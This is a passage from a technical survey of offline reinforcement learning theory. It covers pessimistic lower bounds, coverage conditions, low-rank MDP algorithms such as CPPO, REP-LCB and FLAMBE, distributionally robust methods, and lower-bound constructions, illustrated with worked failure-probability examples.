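V^π − V^{π̂} ≤ c (1 − γ)⁻² √(κ_π · ω_π · rank(Σ_ρ) · log(c'|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / n).

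Here κ_π uses the true feature map, ω_π is the comparison policy's action ratio from the previous section, and Φ and Ψ are the classes of candidate factors φ and μ. The rank of Σ_ρ is at most d and can be much smaller if the data lie in a few feature directions. This version of the theorem requires the data distribution to be the behaviour policy's occupancy.

### Coverage affects how tight the bound is

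A lower bound is valid if it is at most the true value, and tight if it is also close to that value. A lower bound from a version space is valid as long as the true model is in the class and the threshold does not exclude it, regardless of coverage.

Once the data have determined p_1 and p_2, the untried action fails with probability 0.055 per step under feature map A and 0.10 under feature map B, or 0.43 and 0.65 over 10 steps. Both maps remain in the version space, so the pessimistic estimate of the failure probability is 0.65. This estimate is exact if B is the true map and 0.22 too high if A is, so it is an upper bound in both cases.

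The worlds P_0 and P_1 from the section on maximum likelihood are the extreme case. Both are in the version space, so the pessimistic failure probability is 1, and no valid procedure can do better there. When the class does connect the untried pair to the data, the version space reflects that connection automatically, which is the best argument for the method.

Methods that estimate value functions need one assumption for their lower bounds to be valid and another for them to be tight. Subtracting the error bound from a point estimate is usually impractical because the error bound contains C_π, which is rarely available. Jiang and Xie instead start with a class of value functions, keep those that approximately satisfy the one-step value recursion on the data, and take the lowest value any of them assigns to the policy. This lower bound is valid if the policy's true value function is in the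 class. Bellman completeness, a much stronger condition, is needed only for the comparison policy, to make its bound tight. Unlike CPPO's guarantee, theirs also contains the logarithm of the number of policies considered.

In practice, if the search for the worst model stops before finding it, the estimated value is too high and may not be a valid lower bound. Stopping the search over policies early is less serious, because it only gives a worse policy. Uehara and Sun's method requires both searches, and Uehara and colleagues class it as not computationally efficient.

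Jiang and Xie describe a more practical procedure, from a 2021 paper by Xie and co-authors, that avoids searching over policies. It starts with random actions, then repeatedly computes the worst-case value function f for the current policy and multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with f(s,a). The output is a mixture that draws one of the successive policies at random for each episode. If the value functions are linear in known features, the worst-case step is a convex quadratic problem that standard software can solve.

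Uehara and Sun also propose a Bayesian method that needs no explicit penalty. It samples a model from the posterior distribution, improves the policy slightly in that model, and repeats. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, so it need not hold for a particular true system.

### A penalty from learned features

For low-rank MDPs, Uehara and colleagues replace the search for the worst model with a penalty. Their algorithm, REP-LCB, has these steps.

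1. Fit a low-rank model P̂ by maximum likelihood, which gives learned features φ̂.
2. Form the covariance matrix Σ̂ of the learned features in the data, plus a ridge term, and set the penalty at each pair to b̂(s,a) = min(α √(φ̂ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ̂), 2).
3. Find the policy with the highest value in P̂ after subtracting b̂ from the reward.

The penalty has the same form as in pessimistic value iteration, with φ̂ treated as the true feature map. Step 3 is computationally tractable because P̂ is a linear MDP with known features.

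With total reward scaled to be at most 1, Uehara and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparison policy π,

V^π − V^{π̂} ≤ c √(d⁴ ω² κ_π log(|𝓜|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ n)),

where κ_π again uses the true features and ω is the largest value of 1/π_b(a|s). The easier computation has a price in the bound. For d = 2, four equally likely actions and an effective horizon of 10, the factors in front of κ_π and the logarithm imply about 3,000 times as many transitions as CPPO's guarantee for the same relative error, leaving aside the unspecified constants. Uehara and colleagues describe the difference as slight, and neither bound need reflect what the algorithms require in practice.

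Because learned widths don't bound the error at a single pair, the penalised value is not a valid lower bound at every state. What Uehara and colleagues prove, and call almost pessimism, is that for all policies at once

V_{P̂, r−b̂}^π − V_{P, r}^π ≤ c √(ω log(|𝓜|/δ) / ((1 − γ) n)),

where both values are averages over the starting distribution. The penalised value can therefore exceed the true one, but only by the amount on the right.

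The reason is the one-step-back inequality for simulated episodes, which bounds the average error of P̂ by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the average learned width, and the penalty cancels it if α is large enough. The other comes from the first pair of each episode, which has no earlier pair to step back to. Dividing this term by 1 − γ gives its contribution to the error in the value, √(ω E_ρ[g²]/(1 − γ)), where g is the total variation error of P̂.

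With a million candidate models, 10,000 transitions, ω = 4 and an effective horizon of 10, this excess is at most 0.37, which is too large to ignore when the total reward is at most 1. With a million transitions, it is at most 0.037. A verifier has to subtract the excess as well as the penalty. Even then, the bound may fail for some starting states. An average excess of 0.037 could come from overestimating the reward by 1 for 3.7% of patients, or for more if the estimate is too low for the rest.

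The action ratio matters here because α has to grow with √ω to cancel the first term. If the behaviour policy never takes some action, no finite α is enough. The version-space bound remains valid in that case, although it may be very loose.

| Method | The lower bound is valid if | Where it holds | It is tight if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | the system is a linear MDP with the known features | at every state, for the policy the method outputs | elliptical widths are small along that policy's path |
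| CPPO | the true model is in the class | for every policy, from any starting state | the model-based concentrability coefficient is small |
| REP-LCB | the true model is in the class and ω is finite | for every policy, on average over starting states, up to a small excess | κ_π under the true features and ω are both small |

### A small gap to a poor policy

All three theorems on policy choice limit how far the learned policy can fall short of a comparison policy, but they do not guarantee that it is safe. If the best policy that the data cover fails in 30% of episodes and the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05, the learned policy may fail in 35% of episodes and still satisfy the bound. The theorems also contain constants without stated values and coefficients that cannot be computed from the data.

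The pessimistic value resolves this objection because it is computed from the data and, with the stated confidence, the true value is at least that high. In the example with two feature maps, the statement "this policy fails in at most 65% of 10-step episodes" involves no comparison with another policy. A version-space bound also holds for all policies at once, so a learner can pick the policy with the best bound and still validly report that bound. The clinic in the first example couldn't do this with the observed failure rate of the treatment it had picked.

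The comparison can also be useful when the behaviour policy is the comparison policy. The data distribution is then the comparison policy's own occupancy, so every density ratio is 1. If the log contains whole episodes, the share that ended in failure estimates the behaviour policy's failure probability, and adding the guaranteed shortfall gives an absolute bound for the learned policy. This bound may be enough for a hospital with an acceptable record under its current protocol, but computing it still requires a shortfall bound with explicit constants.

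### When the deployed system differs from the logged one

All these bounds assume that the policy will run in the system that produced the data. A robot trained on simulator logs will encounter different friction in the real world, and a hospital's patients change over time. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that protects against both limited data and changes in the system.

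The robust setting allows the next-state distribution at each state-action pair to differ from the logged system's by at most a radius r, measured by total variation or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The change at one pair does not limit the change at another. A policy's robust value is its lowest value over all such changes. The algorithm builds a version space around the maximum-likelihood model, much as CPPO does, but with a separate model for each step. It then scores each policy by its lowest value over every model in the version space and every system within radius r of that model, and outputs the policy with the highest score.

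In the example with two feature maps, the worst model in the version space gives a failure probability of 0.10 per step. With a total variation radius of 0.05, a changed system can raise this to 0.15 at every step, so the bound on the probability of failure within 10 steps rises from 0.65 to 0.80.

The distinction between validity and tightness carries over. If the version space contains the true logged system, the score is a valid lower bound for the policy in every system within the radius. Tightness takes two further conditions. Each model in the version space must predict robust values accurately on average under the data, and the data must cover the best robust policy π* in the changed systems as well as the logged one. For the second condition, Blanchet and colleagues define the coefficient

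C_rob = sup over steps h and changed systems P' of E_{ρ_h}[(d_h^{π*,P'}/ρ_h)²],

where ρ_h is the data distribution at step h and d_h^{π*,P'} is the distribution of the pairs that π* visits at that step in P'. For total variation, the shortfall in robust value is then of order H² √(C_rob/n), where n is the number of episodes, multiplied by a factor for the richness of the model class.

Robust partial coverage may be a stronger condition than its name suggests. Suppose some next state has probability one in a million in the logged system, whatever the action. With a total variation radius of 0.05, a changed system can raise that probability to 0.05, so C_rob is at least 0.05²/10⁻⁶ = 2,500. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.05 allows an increase to only about 0.006, which still makes C_rob at least 40. Both numbers grow without limit as the state becomes rarer. The definition also implies that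 C_rob is infinite when next states are continuous and only the radius restricts the changes, though Blanchet and colleagues don't discuss this. The pessimistic lower bound stays valid in that case, but the theorem no longer limits the shortfall. Keeping C_rob finite would require restricting the changes further, for example to a few physical parameters.

Another drawback of the Kullback–Leibler version is that its error bound contains a factor exp(H/λ), where λ is a constant from an additional assumption. With H = 10 and λ = 1, this factor is about 22,000.

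*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) studies tabular systems and subtracts a data-driven penalty from the robust value estimates instead of searching a version space. This method also needs only partial coverage. For a range of radii, the paper proves a lower bound that matches its upper bound up to polynomial factors of the horizon. When the radius is small enough, the lower bound suggests that learning a robust policy is at least as hard as learning an ordinary one.

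Blanchet and colleagues report that Shi and Chi's analysis avoids the exponential factor. But the bound depends on the smallest positive probability of a pair in the data and on the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. Both can be tiny in a large state space. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether any method for large state spaces can avoid both these dependences and the exponential factor.

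## Collecting more data until every policy is covered

A pessimistic bound stays wide as long as the data fit models that give the policy different values. In the example with two feature maps, a million more records from the same behaviour policy would not show which map is right, but ten trials of the untried action usually would if μ_1 and μ_2 share no next states. A few records collected to tell the models apart can therefore narrow the bound more than a very large log collected for another purpose.

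This argument ultimately implies that a model suitable for verification needs data gathered until the model is accurate for every policy. The verifier then doesn't need a separate coverage argument for each target policy, including policies that nobody has designed yet.

### Accuracy under every policy

Agarwal and colleagues call this goal system identification. Their model may have different transition probabilities P_h at each step h, and the learned version P̂_h must satisfy, for every policy π and every step,

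E_{d_h^π}[TV(P̂_h, P_h)] ≤ ε.

The condition doesn't depend on a reward, so the same model works for any reward. By the simulation lemma, the model's estimate of a failure probability is off by at most H·ε for every policy and every definition of an unsafe state, so a verifier could change the definition after data collection ends.

The guarantee still bounds only the average error, so the model can be completely wrong on some set of state-action pairs. But no policy can reach such a set at any given step with probability greater than ε, because the model's average error under that policy would then exceed ε.

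### Why covering data exist in a low-rank MDP

In a low-rank MDP, the probability that a policy reaches state s' at the next step is v·μ(s'), where v is the policy's mean feature at the current step. The state distributions of all policies at any step are therefore linear combinations of the same d functions μ_1, …, μ_d.

Jiang and Xie use this fact to build covering data. They choose d policies whose state distributions p_1, …, p_d span the largest possible volume. The distribution of any other policy is then c_1 p_1 + … + c_d p_d for some coefficients c_i. Replacing p_i with this distribution would multiply the volume by |c_i|, so |c_i| is at most 1 because the volume is already the largest possible. The policy's probability of being in any state is therefore at most p_1 + … + p_d, which is d times the probability under an equal mixture of the d policies. If the data collector follows this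 mixture and then takes a uniformly random action, every policy's density ratio is at most |A|·d.

With four actions and d = 2, the ratio is at most 8 for any number of states. In the tree with |A|^H leaves, the state distributions at the last step span |A|^H dimensions, so the same argument gives no useful bound.

Someone who already had these d policies for each step could use the maximum-likelihood bound directly. With a million candidate models, δ = 0.05 and a ratio of 8, reaching an average error of 0.005 takes about 11 million records per step. But which policies to use depends on the unknown dynamics, so the learner has to find them while it learns the model.

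### How FLAMBE explores

FLAMBE, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, repeats four operations. In the first round, its exploratory policy takes random actions throughout.

1. For each step h, run the exploratory policy up to that step, take a uniformly random action and record the transition. Repeat this n times and add the records to the earlier ones for the same step.
2. Fit φ̂_h and μ̂_h for each step by maximum likelihood.
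3. Inside the fitted model, find for each step a mixture of policies that covers the feature directions the model can reach.
4. Form the next exploratory policy, which picks one of these mixtures at random, follows it up to its step and then takes random actions.

The third operation needs no new data. The planner starts with Σ equal to the identity matrix and searches for the policy with the highest average of φ̂ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̂, the squared elliptical width, in simulated episodes. If this average is above a threshold β, the planner adds the policy's second-moment matrix to Σ and searches again. Otherwise no policy reaches a poorly covered direction in the model, and the planner stops. Searching over all policies is feasible because values in the fitted model are linear in φ̂. The planner stops after at most 4d·log(1 + 4/β)/β policies.

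Suppose policies in the running example can reach pairs with features (1,0), (0,1) and (0.5, 0.5), and that β = 0.1. The planner alternates between the first two and stops after choosing each nine times, when both squared widths have fallen to 0.1. This splits the data evenly between the two directions, which was the best split in the first section's table.

The planner never selects the action with feature (0.5, 0.5), because another action always has a larger squared width. The planner therefore doesn't correct the mistake if the learner has wrongly adopted map A. The random actions correct it, because with four actions, about one in four records from these states uses the (0.5, 0.5) action.

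### Why the exploration ends

The proof measures progress using the true features, which the algorithm never sees. A state-action pair is known if its squared width, computed from the true features of the data-collecting policies so far, is at most 1. If the exploratory policy has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown pair, the next round adds information in some true feature direction. This can happen only a limited number of times because each step has only d directions.

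So in some round the exploratory policy must have little chance of leaving the known pairs. Since it covers every policy in the fitted model, every other policy must also have little chance of leaving them. The model is accurate on the known pairs, and more data only enlarge this set, so it stays accurate until the algorithm finishes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate in advance how many rounds guarantee such a round, and the algorithm runs that many. The planner's stopping rule only ends the search within each round.

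### The cost of a model that serves every policy

FLAMBE's guarantee takes a number of trajectories of order

H^22 |A|^9 d^7 log(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ε^10,

up to further logarithmic factors, where Φ and Ψ are again the classes of candidate factors.

The tenth power comes from the proof's chain of inequalities. If the model's mean squared error is e, the exploratory policy's chance of leaving the known pairs is of order √e, and the bound for any other policy is of order e^(1/4). A final error of ε thus requires e to be of order ε⁴, which takes about 1/ε⁴ records in each round. The number of rounds grows as e^(−3/2), or 1/ε⁶, so the total number of records grows as 1/ε^10.

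A version that needs less data applies when the transition probabilities have the latent-variable form and every candidate feature map gives probabilities over the latent values. It needs on the order of H^11 |A|^5 d_LV^5/ε³ samples, where d_LV is the number of latent values. As the first section explained, d_LV can be exponentially larger than d, but Agarwal and colleagues expect the two to be similar in many problems.

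Uehara and colleagues further reduce the number of samples needed with REP-UCB, the online counterpart of REP-LCB. In each round, REP-UCB runs its current policy, stops at a random time, takes two uniformly random actions in succession and records both transitions. It then refits the model and adds to the reward a bonus proportional to the learned elliptical width, where REP-LCB subtracts a penalty. The next policy is the best one in the fitted model under this increased reward, so it favors state-action pairs that are either rewarding or poorly covered. REP-UCB needs on the order of d⁴|A|²/(ε²(1 − γ)^5) samples, again up to logarithmic factors.

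REP-UCB needs fewer samples because its guarantee is weaker. The mixture of all the policies it tried is within ε of the best policy for one given reward, but the model may be inaccurate for policies that looked unpromising.

Uehara and colleagues also prove that, for every policy, the value in the fitted model with the bonus is at least the true value minus a small term. If the reward is failure, the fitted value plus that term is an upper bound on the policy's failure probability, averaged over starting states. The bound may be loose for any one policy, but if the highest bound across all policies is low, every policy has a low failure probability. To reach that conclusion, the algorithm would have to search for the policies most likely to fail.

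The table evaluates these rates for 10 steps, four actions, d = d_LV = 2 and ε = 0.05, with all constants and logarithms set to 1. In FLAMBE, ε limits the model's one-step error, while in the other two methods it limits the error in a value. The last row uses the importance-weighting bound from Jiang and Xie's survey for data collected with uniformly random actions, where the episode weights can reach 4^10.

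| Method | What the guarantee covers | Order of the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | every policy and every reward | 3 × 10^42 |
| FLAMBE with latent-variable features | every policy and every reward | 3 × 10^19 |
| REP-UCB | finding a near-optimal policy for one reward | 1 × 10^10 |
| Random actions with reweighted episodes | the value of one policy fixed in advance | 4 × 10^8 |

At this size, random exploration with reweighting has the best bound, and covering a million policies instead of one would add only a logarithmic factor. Longer horizons change the ranking, because the reweighting rate's 4^H factor grows exponentially while the other rates grow as powers of H. REP-UCB's rate becomes smaller than the reweighting rate at about 14 steps, and FLAMBE's main rate does so at about 104 steps. These are all upper bounds, and the algorithms may need far fewer episodes in practice.

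In a later paper, *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, Cheng and Liang (2023) present RAFFLE, an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy and achieves system identification with significantly fewer samples than earlier methods. They also prove a lower bound for every algorithm, which implies that finding a near-optimal policy is strictly harder in low-rank MDPs than in linear MDPs, so some of the extra samples needed to learn the features are unavoidable.

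### Adding new data to an old log

Few verifiers would ignore an existing log. In the example with two feature maps, the log already gives good estimates of p_1 and p_2, so the ten trials are needed only to estimate how the untried action mixes μ_1 and μ_2.

Pooling the log with new data is safe only if both come from the same system. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies the case where the two systems may differ. Zhang and Sinclair describe the case where the system stays the same as relatively well understood. For bandits, which are single-step decision problems, 2024 and 2025 papers by Cheung and Lyu and by Yang and co-authors allowed the system to change, but assumed a fixed number of old records for each action.

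In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are θ·φ(s'|s,a), where the known features φ depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Only the d entries of θ are unknown, so there is much less to learn than in a linear MDP. The system that produced the logged data has its own vector θ_off, and the learner must know an upper bound Δ on the distance between θ_off and θ.

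The algorithm estimates θ once from the new data alone and once from all the data. It builds a confidence region around each estimate, and the region for the pooled estimate grows with Δ. In each episode, it plans with the most favourable θ in both regions. If the log is misleading or thin, the region from the new data still limits the error, so the bound is never worse in order than the bound for an algorithm that ignores the log.

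Zhang and Sinclair measure performance by regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over K new episodes. Without a log, their bound on the regret grows as √K. For a log of M episodes to lower the rate to K^(1/2 − a), where a is between 0 and 1/2, it is enough that

- the coverage τ is at least of order H³ K^(1 + 2a)/M, and
- the ratio Δ/τ is at most of order B/(H^(7/2) d^(1/2) K^(1/2 + a)),

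where B bounds the length of θ. The coverage τ is, with high probability, a lower bound on how much information each logged episode gives about the least covered direction. A better-covered log can therefore tolerate a proportionally larger change in the system.

If τ stays constant, on the order of K² logged episodes and a change Δ of at most about 1/K reduce the regret to order log K. For 1,000 new episodes, that means about a million logged ones and a Δ of about 0.001, ignoring constants. In the paper's example, with K = 1,000, three steps, d = 5 and 150 billion logged episodes, the logged data can't help if τ is below about 10⁻⁷. In simulations on a synthetic system, the algorithm did no worse than a purely online method when Δ was large and much better when it was small.

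The condition on τ applies to every direction, which is more than the pessimistic methods required. Zhang and Sinclair give a counterexample in which covering a single good policy isn't enough, because the best policy in the logged system may be very different from the best one in the new system.

For a verifier, the confidence regions are more useful than the regret bound. At the stated confidence level, θ lies in both regions, and θ determines the transition model. So for any policy, including one chosen after seeing the data, the highest failure probability across the models in both regions is a valid upper bound. But the pooled region depends on Δ, which can't be determined from the log because the log contains no records from the new system.

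### When exploration is dangerous or impossible

Collecting data until every policy is covered means running policies that nobody would want to deploy. In the running example, 19 of the 1,000 logged transitions ended in an unsafe state. If the log had been split evenly between the two directions, about 55 would have. Jiang and Xie point out that the danger is greatest early on, when the learner knows little about the system.

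If the verifier is allowed to run the target policy, about 740 episodes are enough to estimate its failure probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, without a model or any assumption about features. Exploring to cover every policy makes sense only if there are many target policies or the target policy isn't known yet. It doesn't help much if the target policy is too dangerous to run, because an algorithm that explores every reachable direction is likely to be dangerous too.

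A milder option is to add a little randomness to the behaviour policy. Suppose a clinic follows its protocol for 95% of decisions and picks uniformly among four acceptable treatments for the other 5%. Each of these treatments then has probability at least 0.0125, so the action ratio ω is at most 80, whereas before it could be infinite. REP-LCB's guarantee then applies when comparing against any policy with a finite relative condition number. But the number of records it needs grows with ω², so it may take up to 400 times as many as with uniformly random treatment, where ω is 4. Jiang and Xie report that industrial recommendation-type systems with a single decision often include a small amount of random choice for a similar reason.

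Exploration also requires control over the system. FLAMBE restarts every episode from the same state, and REP-UCB restarts from a fixed starting distribution. A robot that has broken an arm, or a patient who has had a bad reaction, can't go back to the start. The bounds also contain factors of |A| because the algorithms take uniformly random actions, so the theorems are of little use when there are thousands of actions. Both problems are smaller in a simulator, but the resulting certificate applies only to the simulator, and extending it to the real system again requires a bound on the difference between the two.

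The decision to stop also depends on the assumptions about the model. FLAMBE's number of rounds is a formula in d, H, |A| and the accuracy, and the planner's test uses features from the candidate class. Suppose a system looks like a low-rank MDP with d = 2, except that one sequence of 20 binary actions leads to an unsafe state. Random actions find the sequence about once in a million episodes, so 10,000 episodes miss it with probability 99%. A model without that state then fits all the data, and the planner finds no uncovered direction. The guarantee does not hold, because the true system was never in the class.

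## How much structure the guarantees need, and whether data can test it

A linear MDP guarantees both linear values for every policy and Bellman completeness. Methods that don't use a transition model often assume only the linear values, or only that a given class contains the target policy's value function. The usual reason, given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024), is that a value function is often much simpler than the transition model behind it, and a class rich enough to contain the true model may be too large to learn from.

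Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage can't, in general, make up for the weaker assumption. Since 2020, theorists have built small artificial systems that support the conjecture. In each one, the assumption about values holds exactly and the data cover the policy well by some standard measure, but a learner still needs an enormous number of records.

### Linear values without linear transitions

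Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's value is linear in d known features of length at most 1. Their data cover all feature directions equally, with second-moment matrix I/d, so the relative condition number is at most d for every policy. This is the best possible coverage of the least-covered direction. In a linear MDP, a moderate number of records would be enough.

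Let m = d/2. Each step of the system has m ordinary states and one extra state. The first action always leads to the next step's extra state, and the second leads to the next step's copy of the current state. In ordinary state c, the first action has feature coordinate c equal to 1, and the second has coordinate m + c equal to 1. The extra state's feature, under either action, has 1/√m in each of the first m coordinates. The data contain each ordinary state-action pair equally often but never the extra state, where the target policy starts.

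Ordinary states give zero reward until the last step, when the reward is randomly +1 or −1 with mean r, where r is either 0 or m^(−H/2). The extra state's rewards are proportional to r and chosen to keep all values linear.

The error grows as the learner works backwards.

1. At the last step, N records give r to within about 1/√N. The extra state's feature adds m coordinates with weight 1/√m each, so its value is √m·r, with an error of about √m/√N.
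2. One step earlier, the first action takes all m ordinary states to this extra state, so their estimated values all have the same error.
3. The extra state of that step adds m copies of the error and divides by √m. The error therefore grows by √m again, and the same happens at every earlier step.

With d = 8, the error doubles at each step. The target policy has value 0 if r = 0 and value 1 otherwise, so telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 4^H records, about a million for 10 steps and a trillion for 20. Wang and colleagues prove that every method needs on the order of (d/2)^H records. In a second version, the transitions are random and only two states at the last step give a reward, so errors in transition probabilities can grow in the same way.

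The transition probabilities in this system can't be linear. The first action leads from every ordinary state to the next extra state with probability 1. If transitions were linear, the same action in the extra state would lead there with probability √m, which is an impossible 2 when d = 8. The values can still be linear, because rewards can make up the difference.

For ordinary regression, Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the squared error containing the product C_1·C_2·…·C_H. Each C_h compares two second-moment matrices at step h: one for the features reached by taking a recorded transition and then following the target policy, and one for the data. Over 20 steps, the product is 2.7 if every factor is 1.05 and about 3,300 if every factor is 1.5. In the hard system, each factor is at least d/2. Under Bellman completeness, the product disappears, and a number of records polynomial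 in d and H is enough.

The hard system needs a special alignment, in which many recorded states lead to one unrecorded state and pass on errors of the same sign. The example doesn't show that ordinary systems behave this way, but Wang and colleagues point out that Fujimoto and co-authors had already observed error amplification in offline learning experiments in 2019.

### Exact data at the wrong points

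A few records from the extra states would have solved that problem, so Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, lets a helper choose the best dataset in advance. The helper knows every candidate system but not which one is real. The learner then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each chosen state-action pair, as if it had infinitely many records there.

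Exact data can cover a feature direction and still not determine the value weight in that direction. Take a discount of 0.9 and a record with feature (0.9, 0), reward 0 and next feature (1, 0). If θ is the vector of value weights, the value recursion gives 0.9·θ_1 = 0 + 0.9·θ_1, which is true for every θ_1. This can't happen in a linear MDP, because next-state probabilities are linear in the feature. They sum to 1 at (0.9, 0), so they would sum to about 1.11 at (1, 0), where they must also sum to 1.

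In Zanette's hard system, each action is a vector a with non-negative entries and length at most 1. The action leads to a second state, which offers the same actions, with probability a·w/γ (capped at 1), where w is a hidden direction. Otherwise the episode ends. One additional action gives a reward of ½ and ends the episode. In the first of two possible worlds, every other action gives zero reward. In the second, action a gives a reward of a·w − γ if this is positive and zero otherwise.

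The best achievable value after action a is 0 in the first world and a·w in the second, so it is linear in both. The worlds differ only in a small cap of actions close to w. With 12 features and a discount of 0.99, the helper must choose more than five million actions to guarantee that at least one falls in the cap. A learner that can adapt to what it observes finds the best policy by trying 12 policies, because it can work out w from the transition probabilities.

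In this system only the best policy's values need to be linear. Zanette proves a similar bound when every policy's values are linear, as long as the helper picks individual state-action pairs instead of running policies. But Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that no data distribution keeps the density ratios bounded across Zanette's systems, so poor coverage could still explain the result.

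### A bounded density ratio and a hidden subset

Foster and colleagues rule out that explanation with a system that has very many middle states, restated here in terms of failures. From the start, one action leads to an end state with a known outcome. The other leads to a random member of a hidden subset of the middle states. Members of the subset lead to an unsafe state X with probability α and otherwise to a safe state Y. The remaining middle states lead to a state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. Z ends in failure with probability α/β, so every middle state has the same failure probability, α.

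| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, the target policy's failure probability | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Failure probability from Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recorded transitions from middle states to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

The target policy takes the second action. The data include transitions from the start and from all middle states, but none from Z, which no policy can reach. Every policy's density ratio is at most 16, and there are only two candidate value functions. But the last row of the table is the same in both worlds. To tell the two worlds apart, a learner must find the same middle state in more than one record, for instance once as the state reached from the start and once as the state where another transition begins.

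Foster and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. If each state is an image of 100 black or white pixels, half a billion records aren't enough to tell the possible environments apart reliably.

The difficulty arises because the log includes middle states that no policy can reach, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Without those states, the share of logged middle states leading to X would be α. Foster and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for data drawn from policies' occupancies, in which the number of records needed grows either with a power of S or exponentially with the density ratio or the effective horizon.

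This system is a low-rank MDP of rank 5, because every next state comes from a mixture of five distributions. It does not satisfy the assumption of a small class of candidate models, because the number of possible subsets is exponential in S. The cause is the same as in the M-state system of Agarwal and colleagues, but there a log of random actions was enough to evaluate one fixed policy, whereas here even that is impossible.

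Completeness fails for the same reason. Applying one step of world 2's dynamics to world 1's value function gives different values inside and outside the hidden subset, so a complete class would need a function for every possible subset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that completeness is also non-monotone, meaning that a richer class can violate it more severely. Enlarging the class to make realizability more plausible may therefore destroy completeness.

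Foster and colleagues note that realizability and a bounded density ratio are enough when transitions are deterministic. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability alone is enough if, after any state-action pair, the probability of each next state is at most a constant times its weight in the data. Z violates this condition.

### What whole trajectories add

Recording whole episodes would also solve the hidden-subset problem, because the share of the target policy's episodes that end in X is α. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves more generally that complete episodes are enough to find a good policy if every policy's values are linear in known features, one behaviour policy produced the data, and every policy's density ratio is at most C. On the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy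 within ε of the best. That is about 7 × 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, when C = 8, H = 10, d = 2 and ε is 1 out of a possible 10.

The proof uses a 2023 result by Weisz and co-authors, which shows that a system is a linear MDP if every policy's values are linear and there are no states where the choice of action hardly matters. The learner can therefore skip such states by following an episode through them, adding up the rewards, and resuming where the choice matters again. Isolated transitions don't allow this because they don't include the rest of the episode.

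The learner doesn't know which states to skip, so it searches over all candidate rules for skipping. It rejects rules that leave the estimated values too uncertain, then picks the remaining rule with the highest estimated value. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to do this search. Their assumption about values already implies that skipping the right states yields a linear MDP, so the result doesn't show that coverage can replace structure.

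Jia and colleagues study how to evaluate one given policy, assuming only that the function class contains this policy's value function. They construct systems with two actions and a density ratio of order H³ in which the number of whole trajectories needed still grows exponentially with H.

Jia and colleagues explain that this happens because a learner can't distinguish states to which every candidate function gives the same values. In a large state space, it can only pool them and average their recorded transitions. Jia and colleagues prove that the number of records needed depends on coverage in this pooled system. In the hidden-subset example, the target policy never reaches Z in the real system, but the pooled middle states lead there three times in eight. No record starts at Z, so the data don't cover the pooled system at all, although they cover the real one well.

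### Knowing only the best policy's values

Pessimistic methods need coverage of only one good policy, but they can need more structure than a Bellman-complete function class provides. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, assume a function class that contains the best policy's value function and satisfies Bellman completeness, and a log in which the best policy's density ratio is at most 2. These conditions let a learner narrow the value function down to a small set, but Liu and colleagues prove that they aren't enough to choose a policy.

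In their system, the first choice is between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random state in a large group B. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and leads to a large group A. States in B lead to a final state where a recorded action z gives a reward of 1. States in A lead to a different final state where z gives 0, one of two unrecorded actions gives 1, and the other gives −2.

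The best achievable value is 1 from either group, so the value function doesn't show which group a state belongs to. A careful learner takes z at the end and needs to know whether u or v leads to B. It can learn this from the first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or from two records that contain the same state, which takes on the order of √S records. With Δ = 0.01, a learner that guesses loses about 0.5 on average, although the first rewards differ by only 0.01. For whole trajectories, a longer version of the system gives a lower bound equal to the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², divided by a polynomial in H.

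The transitions in this system have rank 4, and, as in the hidden-subset system, there is no small class of transition models. If there were one, Uehara and Sun's method could compute the value of "take u, then z" in every remaining model. Candidate value functions for the best policy don't give the value of any other policy.

Liu and colleagues split the learner's shortfall into an estimation error and a term for the difficulty of deciding among the remaining candidates. The second term is small if the best action beats the others by a clear margin in every state, or if a penalty keeps policies close to a reference policy. In the penalised setting with completeness, the shortfall is of order √(C/n), where C is the best policy's density ratio.

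They also study low Bellman rank, a condition that exploration algorithms often use. For every policy π and candidate value function f, it requires the average one-step error of f under π to be a dot product X(π)·W(f) of two d-dimensional vectors. In a linear MDP with linear candidate functions, X(π) is the policy's mean feature, and the error at each state-action pair is also linear in that pair's features. Low Bellman rank requires only the policy averages to be linear in X(π).

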